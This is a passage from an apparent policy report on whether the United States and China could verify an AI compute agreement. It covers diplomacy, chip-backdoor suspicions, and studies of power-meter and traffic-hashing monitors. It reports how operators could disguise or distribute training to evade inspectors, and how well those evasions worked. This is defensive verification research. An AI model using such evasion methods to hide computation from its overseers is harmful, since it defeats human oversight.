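Chinese officials have long maintained that openness about intentions, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, matters more than openness about numbers. They also say that a weaker state cannot safely reveal as much as a stronger one. This second argument is stronger when applied to inspection. If inspections let each country locate 100 of the other's warheads that it could not otherwise have found, China would have exposed up to a sixth of its stockpile and the United States less than 2 per cent. In Coe and Vaynman's model,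 the same access would transfer more value from China than from the United States, so reciprocity would not be enough to compensate China.

China also objects to American missile defence, which would be most effective against a small retaliatory force. In May 2026 it joined Russia in saying that Trump's planned Golden Dome shield threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Their statement also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, which had lapsed, but China did not offer to join one.

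It is hard to know how far this reasoning applies to AI. The United States is again ahead in computing power, and China might see a common compute threshold as a way to preserve that lead, although the reference agreement does not cap anyone's training runs. China would have a stronger objection to the exposure, because a country with fewer advanced chips may lose more when a rival learns where they are and how they are being used.

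### Consultations suspended over Taiwan

US and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control consultations in nearly five years. The American side wanted practical steps to reduce risk and more openness about China's nuclear build-up. It later complained that Beijing had not responded substantively to its proposals.

In July 2024 China suspended the consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that Beijing was following Moscow's example by refusing to separate arms control from other disputes. New START's inspections had ended similarly, in a dispute over Ukraine. An AI agreement would face the same danger. Technical safeguards would do little to reduce it, because China's objection to the arms sales had nothing to do with what the consultations might reveal.

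At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control negotiations, and that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. China seems much more willing to discuss preventing accidental war than the number of weapons it has.

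### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, a technique for muffling an explosion. American scientists had described this technique to the Soviet delegates in 1959. China denied the allegation and accused the United States of inventing excuses to resume its own testing.

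Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network, said the network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Later that month another State Department official cited a magnitude of 2.75 recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. The monitoring organisation confirmed that the station had picked up two seismic events 12 seconds apart, but said they were too small for it to judge their cause with confidence. The network can reliably detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more.

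A magnitude of 2.75 is consistent with a wide range of explosion sizes. By the formula given earlier for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, it corresponds to about 5 tons of explosive in ordinary rock. If a cavity made the signal ten times smaller, the explosion would have been about 54 tons, and with the 700-fold reduction that the Berkner panel thought possible in theory, it would have been nearly 4,000 tons. These estimates are rough because the formula was meant for much larger explosions and China's test site at Lop Nur has its own geology. The event could also have been a small earthquake or an ordinary industrial blast.

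Each government had an interest in its own account. Three months before the accusation, Trump had ordered preparations for nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so a Chinese violation was useful to him. China would deny a test whether or not it had carried one out. The monitoring organisation's statement does not rule out a Chinese test, because its network could miss a small enough one. An on-site inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

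### Suspicion of American chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The administration noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. Nvidia said its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, which are hidden means of access that could let an outsider collect information or shut a device down. The Cyberspace Administration published no technical evidence of either.

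The complaint had a real basis, since American politicians were proposing to put a monitoring function into chips sold to China so that they could catch smugglers. It might also have been partly a bargaining tactic, or a way to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. The reference agreement might need similar equipment for a different purpose, and Chinese engineers would have to be convinced that it served only that purpose.

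American export rules have since given Beijing another reason for suspicion. Since January 2026, chips such as the H200, a more powerful Nvidia model, have had to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says this heightened Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors, and that accepting the tests would amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. The objection to Washington's authority would remain even if the chips had not been tampered with.

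These chips matter for verification because of the number involved. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that Washington approved sales of up to 75,000 H200s each to about ten Chinese companies. At the processing rate used in this report's opening example, 75,000 H200s working together would cross a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. American sales records would at least show that the chips existed, but China has bought few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" in November as China builds its own supply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Fudan University says Chinese-designed AI chips already made up more than 41 per cent of shipments in the domestic market in 2025.

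Fear of backdoors therefore makes an agreement harder to verify by leading China to replace American chips with its own. American sales records don't cover the Chinese chips, so Washington would need more access inside China to count them.

Each country is now suspicious of the other's finished products. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, lists American restrictions on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and network-connected power inverters. In China, the national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this pattern of reciprocal action worrying.

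### Charges of copying

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that send huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model without the competitor's permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Before the May summit, the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based mainly in China. The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions,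 and Xiao reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and AI hegemonism.

Outsiders cannot easily judge these charges, because the evidence is mostly private account records held by the companies that say they are the victims. The charges would still influence any negotiation, because a company that believes a rival can extract much of a model's value just by asking it questions will be very reluctant to let officials from the rival's country near the data centre where the model is trained. Distillation also makes a compute threshold less reliable, since a company that trains on a stronger model's outputs may need less computation to reach a given level of ability.

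### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China began official talks on AI in May 2024 with a meeting in Geneva. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results modest and the Lima statement the most significant advance. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the planned second round did not take place.

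Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the spokesman as saying that the two countries needed to work together on development and governance, without listing any subjects for discussion. Washington did not issue a matching announcement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this difference as an early sign that the two sides were not equally prepared.

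Describing the American aim, Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University observes that this shifts attention from what the two states do to a threat they share. That makes talks easier to start. But both governments could keep criminals from obtaining a model while training ever larger ones, so the protocol would not need to limit either government's training.

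Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade talks and reports in a single sentence that a dialogue on AI took place.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments went further and published separate texts that both establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the texts side by side. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The next exchange would occur "by" November according to the American text and "in" November according to the Chinese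 one.

These differences are trivial, though one already shows some strain. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text did not use it. Two governments that published separate versions of a binding treaty would have more serious trouble.

The texts also left out how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would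 first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Even a well-designed channel would rely mainly on self-reporting, so a government could report an accident the other side would notice anyway and keep quiet about one inside a laboratory. The channel could still keep one side from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which Xiao warns could easily happen, particularly if that side has little time to investigate.

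Neither president spoke of limiting development. Before the September summit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi was more measured and said the two countries should ensure that AI is always under human control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

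### An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Before the November summit, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. According to Mint, he described the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. Of these aims, sharing testing practices comes closest to verification, but each government would learn only how the other might test a model, without gaining a right to examine the other's models or learn the results.

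On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xiao had recommended in September that the governments avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that competition for AI supremacy would not affect what the two presidents had agreed about military decisions.

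That agreement is poorly documented. It rests mainly on Bessent's interview with CNBC, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent's wording also changed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but might not violate the second. According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader aim that does not single out the military.

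Washington and Beijing may well have agreed in substance, but the Shenzhen understanding was oral. The number of inspections in 1962 and the sampling terms in Pyongyang in 2008 were also discussed orally, and in both cases the governments later disagreed about what their negotiators had said. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work in practice. It would be unusually hard to verify, because an officer who reviews an attack for ten minutes and one who approves it without reading would leave much the same evidence for an outside observer.

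The passages on AI that the two governments published in May and September do not mention inspections, verification or limits on training, and Bessent did not mention them when he described the Shenzhen understanding. Neither government has publicly asked the other to accept foreign inspectors at a data centre, so the diplomacy so far gives little evidence of whether either would agree.

### Who would do the checking

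The Asia Society analysis argues that distrust is only part of the problem, because neither government has an institution with both the ability to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. It calls this the expertise–authority gap and blames it for the short life of the Geneva talks, which generalist diplomats and White House staff ran.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing models. But companies take part voluntarily, and the centre cannot stop a release. The White House forced out its new director in April 2026, four days after he started. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. China has several ministries and security agencies with an interest in AI, but Asia Society finds no body with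 clear authority to evaluate the risks of the country's most advanced models.

The June order shows how the trade-off between transparency and security could arise before inspections begin. It sets up a process for testing whether a model has dangerous cyber abilities, and encourages companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the test secret because publishing the thresholds could reveal what its own hackers can do. An agreement that defined dangerous models by their abilities would require Washington to share such thresholds with Beijing. A compute threshold has faults, but both sides can put one in an agreement without revealing anything.

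Chinese specialists tend to recommend starting small. One Tsinghua scholar, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow topics such as technical exchanges on safety testing and communication about incidents. Xiao suggests designated emergency contacts in each government, a joint technical group on testing and incident reporting, and meetings in third countries, where scientists need not worry that taking part will cause them visa problems later. Xiao also concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda and has left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

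Xi's position on monitoring is ambiguous. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for laws, "technological monitoring" and early warning systems to keep AI secure and controllable. In context, he seems to be advising countries on what to build at home. The speech shows that the Chinese leadership accepts the need to watch what AI systems do, as an agreement would require. But a government can favour extensive monitoring of its own companies and still strongly oppose showing the results to a rival.

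### What surveys have tested

Distrust between the two publics is easy to document. In the Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey of American adults, 77 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of China, down from 81 per cent a year earlier, and 33 per cent called it an enemy of the United States, down from 42 per cent. Because these opinions shifted this much in a year, they are probably not a fixed obstacle to agreement.

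The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published the most relevant experiment in *World Politics* in 2024. They studied the security dilemma, in which one state arms because it feels threatened, a second sees this as aggression and arms in response, and both end up less safe. The dilemma is worse when people do not realise that their own country's defensive measures look threatening to other countries. They ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found evidence that ordinary people in both countries fail to realise this.

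The experiments also tested perspective taking, or considering how a situation looks to the other side, which many scholars had recommended as a remedy. It helped less than those scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their own country's identity or goals. People who try to see the South China Sea as Beijing does, for example, may conclude that Beijing wants more than they had thought.

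This matters for inspection because several of the failures described earlier involved a similar misunderstanding. Kennedy did not fully understand why inspections frightened Moscow, and American officials misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction. Correcting such misunderstandings may not be enough, because the experiments suggest that understanding the other side's fears does not always make people more accommodating. However, officials with access to intelligence and years of experience may respond differently from survey respondents.

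In an earlier experiment, published in *International Security*, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a government that backs down in a territorial crisis. Public disapproval depended partly on how the leadership justified its decision, and appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, for instance, reduced it. A leader who wanted an inspection agreement might be able to prepare public opinion in a similar way, but the study did not test accepting foreign inspectors, which is a different kind of concession.

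None of these studies measured whether people would accept foreign inspectors in their country's AI data centres. An experiment could describe an agreement to Chinese and American respondents, varying whether inspectors see the chips themselves or only a yes-or-no result, and whether the other country must accept identical inspections. Comparing responses to the different versions would show whether people object to foreigners in general, to the loss of secrets or to unequal treatment.

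### Why public distrust is weak evidence

General survey questions about China do not measure support for a particular treaty. A respondent who dislikes the Chinese government may still think it would keep an agreement, and one who expects cheating may want an agreement because it would include inspections. In the early 1980s, polls found that most Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, although many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one.

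Distrust can therefore increase the demand for inspection without making agreement impossible. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a government had to be 75 per cent confident in its rival if it had no monitoring, but only 33 per cent confident if it had intrusive inspections. If a survey showed that confidence had dropped from 80 to 50 per cent, an informal understanding would be ruled out, but a well-verified treaty could still be possible. The survey would not measure how much the inspections would expose, which also affects whether a treaty is possible. Ordinary respondents cannot judge that, and even the specialists in Field Test 34 were surprised by which secrets leaked.

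The public would not negotiate the agreement. In China the leadership would decide, and survey respondents there may hesitate to contradict what they take to be official policy, so their answers could partly reflect the government's current position. In the United States the Senate would have to approve a treaty, and the views of generals, intelligence officials and companies would probably count for more there than national polls, as the Joint Chiefs' views did in the 1963 test ban debate.

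Public opinion could still matter somewhat. A president facing an election might reject an agreement that opponents could call a surrender of secrets to Beijing, and Chinese leaders have often cited public anger when refusing to compromise. But the official decisions to suspend the nuclear consultations because of Taiwan and to impose new chip restrictions three days before Shenzhen are better evidence than public opinion of how the two governments weigh cooperation against their other aims.

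## Measurements of how well AI training can be detected

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted the reference agreement, they would need instruments that can distinguish a training run from a data centre's other work. Researchers published several tests of such instruments in 2026. Almost all of these tests concern declared sites, where inspectors know the building and can attach a meter. Meters can't help inspectors find undeclared sites.

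At a declared site, inspectors mainly need to know whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one to answer queries (inference).

### Readings from a single chip

AI chips report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used more than 1,400 records of these readings to teach a classifier to recognise AI training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the classifier was about 98 per cent accurate overall but caught only 43 per cent of the best-disguised training. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

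Gargiulo and Kulp measured power use from outside the chip, with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip periodically updates the numbers inside the model, which it never does during inference.

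They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the samples for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a test aimed at that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. It raises an alarm when an H200 GPU's supply current looks different from recordings made during declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The AI model was tiny by today's standards, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the monitor.

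The monitor's weak point is the original recording. If the recording omits some of the declared work, the monitor raises alarms about that work, and inspectors can see that something is wrong. But if the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training while seeming to work normally. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know to be training, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

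One false alarm is too little data to estimate a reliable rate. If the rate held, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips at once. They would also need a probe on each chip they monitored. Few governments would welcome that much foreign equipment inside their servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the probes would require inspectors to be on site continuously.

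### The rhythm of a training run

A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether such a meter could detect training. About once a second, the chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm because the mix of requests changes constantly.

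The training rhythm drifts, since every step has to wait for the slowest chip. In simulations, a test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and his co-authors therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how much each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score:

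score = average of (prominence of the chosen frequency − size of the jump from the previous frame)

A real training rhythm scores well because it is prominent and its frequency changes slowly. Random fluctuations can also be prominent, but they are scattered across frequencies, so linking them requires large jumps in frequency. The researchers set the alarm level so that 1 per cent of lawful five-minute windows would exceed it.

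At that false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 per cent of simulated runs whose operators were not hiding anything. The meter has to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

The researchers also simulated eight kinds of concealment. Most barely worked, but the strongest hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. A large run lasts for weeks, however, so inspectors can accumulate evidence. In the paper's method, each window contributes a factor

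e = 1/(2√p)

where p is roughly the share of lawful windows that score at least as high. Inspectors multiply the factors together and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that outscores 99 per cent of lawful ones contributes a factor of 5, so five of them in a row would be enough. About three-quarters of lawful windows contribute a factor below 1, which lowers the product. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1 per cent however long the inspectors watch.

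With this rule, inspectors would have caught 87 per cent of the best-concealed runs within a day. Most of the others gave so little evidence that the test would probably never have caught them. In a small experiment on one chip, hiding a run this way required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. A government that expected a decisive advantage might still accept that much extra computation.

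The biggest limitation is that all the power data were simulated. The simulation's training component draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference component themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. Some lawful work, including certain kinds of inference and ordinary repetitive programs, also uses power in a rhythm similar to training. Equipment that smooths a site's demand to protect the grid could weaken the signal, in which case inspectors would want a meter closer to the chips.

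The simulated site was also supposed to be doing mostly inference. Under the reference agreement, many of the most important sites would be training declared models, so inspectors would learn nothing new by detecting a training rhythm there. They would need to know whether the declared run was larger than stated, or whether another was taking place alongside it.

### Counting what the chips did

To answer those questions, inspectors would have to measure the amount of computation. Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use should limit how many operations it could have performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how tight this limit is. They describe a chip's power use as

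P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P₀ is the power that the chip draws for everything else. A meter measures only P.

The difficulty is that r varies. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, operations of the same declared type used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A high reading could therefore come from declared work alone, if it used a lot of energy, or from declared work that used less energy together with undeclared work.

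The paper's main result is β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at full declared capacity. Hidden work needs both spare energy and spare time. If declared work uses a share h of capacity, the paper's measurements give approximately

β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit. It rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used. The second is the time limit, which falls as declared work uses more of the machine's capacity. The factor of 2 allows for hidden work that uses a simpler number format, which the chip can process twice as fast. This is also why β can exceed 1. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. At that point, the reading cannot rule out hidden computation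 equal to 116 per cent of declared capacity.

The figure of 1.16 is a worst case because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheater at once. In a laboratory test, the researchers hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity. The true maximum for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 when a meter is combined only with a check on the declared number format.

Inspectors could lower the ceiling if they knew more. Each row of this table includes the conditions above it.

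| What inspectors also know or assume | Highest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI computation tested | 0.071 |
| That the chip's background power is in the range for a chip in use | 0.059 |

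Even the second row requires inspectors to observe a chip's clock speed, which no available method lets them do without trusting the operator. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without that observation, re-running the work would leave the ceiling at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what a cheater would compute. The 0.059 figure therefore shows what power readings might contribute under favourable conditions rather than what inspectors could achieve today.

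Suppose a cluster could do at most 3.1×10²⁵ operations in 90 days, as in this report's opening example, and the results for one chip applied to the whole cluster. A share of 1.16 would then allow about 3.6×10²⁵ hidden operations, more than three times a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the 0.41 achieved in the laboratory would allow 1.3×10²⁵. At 0.059, the cluster would need about 16 months to hide a run as large as the threshold.

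But the results may not scale up this way. The researchers measured one model of chip, using its built-in energy counter instead of an external meter, and have no equivalent calculation for a whole data centre. The operator of a large site could also choose how to distribute declared work among its chips, which adds uncertainty.

### Recognising and counting

The same three researchers found power readings good at detecting training and poor at limiting hidden computation. These findings are compatible because the two papers use the readings differently. In the first, the researchers look for a pattern in how power changes from second to second, which can be visible even if nobody knows how much energy each operation used. In the second, they add up the energy over a whole period, and the total doesn't preserve that pattern.

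The two papers also consider different kinds of hidden work. Recognition succeeds when the chips train a model in synchronised steps. The counting paper allows any computation, including useless operations on zeros, so part of its figure of 1.16 is computation that no cheater would want. It also allows for the worst combination of conditions, whereas the recognition paper tested eight specific kinds of concealment, and a better one may exist.

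Power readings would be most useful at a site declared as inference-only, where any large training run would be a violation, and much less useful at a site with a declared training run. Negotiators could make inspections easier by requiring companies to train and serve models in separate buildings, but this would be costly for companies that move chips between training and serving as demand changes.

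### One false accusation in a thousand

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors who check 1,000 lawful runs should expect to make one false accusation on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In the simulations of facility power, the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 lawful runs, which is consistent with the intended rate.

Suppose that one undeclared run is hidden among the 1,000 lawful ones and inspectors have an 87 per cent chance of catching it. On average they would raise 0.87 correct alarms and one false one, so an alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than correct. With ten undeclared runs, about 90 per cent of alarms would be correct. As with Iraq's obstruction, what a government should conclude from an alarm depends on how much cheating it already expected. Washington might regard an alarm at a Chinese site as near-proof,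 while Beijing, remembering the search of the *Yinhe*, might regard it as another American mistake.

The accused government would have to either expose unrelated work or look guilty. It could not clear itself by blaming a faulty meter, because the reading might be accurate and the lawful work might resemble training. The same site could then set off the alarm repeatedly. The country with more monitored sites would also face more false accusations, even if both countries were equally honest.

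A second check would help if it failed for different reasons from the first. If an independent check wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of false alarms, inspectors would falsely accuse only one lawful run in 100,000. A second power meter would not be independent, because the same lawful pattern of power use would probably set it off too. Inspectors could also raise the alarm threshold, but then they would miss more real violations. The least damaging arrangement is probably for inspectors to respond to an alarm with a confidential question, and to make an accusation only if other evidence supports it.

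### Recording a cluster's traffic

The data that a cluster sends and receives is one possible source of independent evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record all of it without showing it to inspectors in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes while the operator keeps the data.

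Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. There, computers would re-run the declared work and check that it produced the recorded results. The inspectors would learn whether the records matched without seeing what they contained. If a fraction q of the records were false, k random checks would find at least one with probability

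1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the cluster handles, so the method would suit even very large sites.

Most such designs need a processor that both governments trust, which is hard to provide because a manufacturer could build in a flaw that nobody would find. In this design, each side needs to trust only its own processors. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of the signals so that it can check the other's equipment. The host can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, which guards against the kind of spying alleged at the camera relay stations in Iraq.

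The device also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that might carry hidden messages. Each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

Nobody has built the complete device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The device is meant to keep the results of an undeclared computation from leaving the cluster, but it would not stop an operator from running one. It also assumes that guards or sensors have closed every route out other than the monitored cables. Even those cables would leave a gap. AI models do not always give exactly the same output when re-run, and the small differences could carry information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three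 days. The researchers think making the computations exactly repeatable could largely close this gap.

### Sites that nobody has declared

A government that intends to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors could detect 96 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent elsewhere (the second figure is invented), a cheater would go elsewhere and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught, even if the meters at declared sites were improved.

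The largest data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see them and they use a lot of electricity. But newer training methods need far less communication between chips, so a developer could spread a training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Rahman (2026) simulated such runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assuming a particularly strict rule that requires operators to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Rahman works at MIRI, which favours strict limits on AI.

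Even under that rule, he estimates that a developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million of hardware at unregistered sites, or 10²⁶ FLOP with about $3.8 billion. The hardware for the smaller run would cost about three times as much as it would at a single site, and the model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with about 6.4×10²⁴ FLOP. These inefficiencies would deter most companies, but $31 million is a trivial sum for either government.

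Rahman concludes that sites this small would escape monitoring of heat and electricity use. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because most of it is encrypted and each site could run on less bandwidth than an average American household connection provides. The power-meter method would not apply, because nobody would have attached a meter and its designers excluded training that does not run in synchronised steps.

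He rates several other ways to find or prevent distributed runs:

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet capacity | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium |
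| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not measurements. The right-hand column matters more for a US–China agreement, and nothing in it is rated above medium. Whistleblowing illustrates the difference. A distributed training run needs many people to install and maintain equipment, and any of them could report it, but a foreign whistleblower programme would struggle to reach or protect workers on a secret state project.

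The simulation's estimates are uncertain because the largest published run using these methods used 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of 10²⁵, and the results for larger runs are extrapolations. Rahman is confident that distributed runs could cross the proposed thresholds, but much less sure of their cost and quality above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A chip register would make a distributed training run harder to hide because it needs more chips than a centralised one. But checking where chips are requires features that existing chips lack and Beijing distrusts. Washington would also need access to Chinese production records or factories to count the chips China makes. Challenge inspections would require access to places the host had never agreed to open. Work on meters and traffic recording could make inspections at declared sites less intrusive, but finding undeclared ones would still depend on the kinds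 of access that governments have usually resisted most.

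## Designs for inspecting AI development, and what they would reveal

Governments would still need a procedure for judging compliance from the readings of power meters and traffic recorders. Three long studies from 2024 and 2025 propose such procedures. All three assume that a government may use its full resources to cheat, but disagree about how soon inspectors could start and which machines they could trust.

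### Three designs and their timetables

In the earliest of the three, MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume strong political will and governments that are closely involved in AI development. Under those conditions, they think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately. Most of the other methods they review would need years of research first. They argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. They would also rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many small sites train a model together.

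*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But the layers are less independent than this suggests, because a government that confined a secret project to a few loyal people would weaken all three of the layers that rely on people.

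Baker and colleagues' RAND working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and gives no overall timetable. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work.

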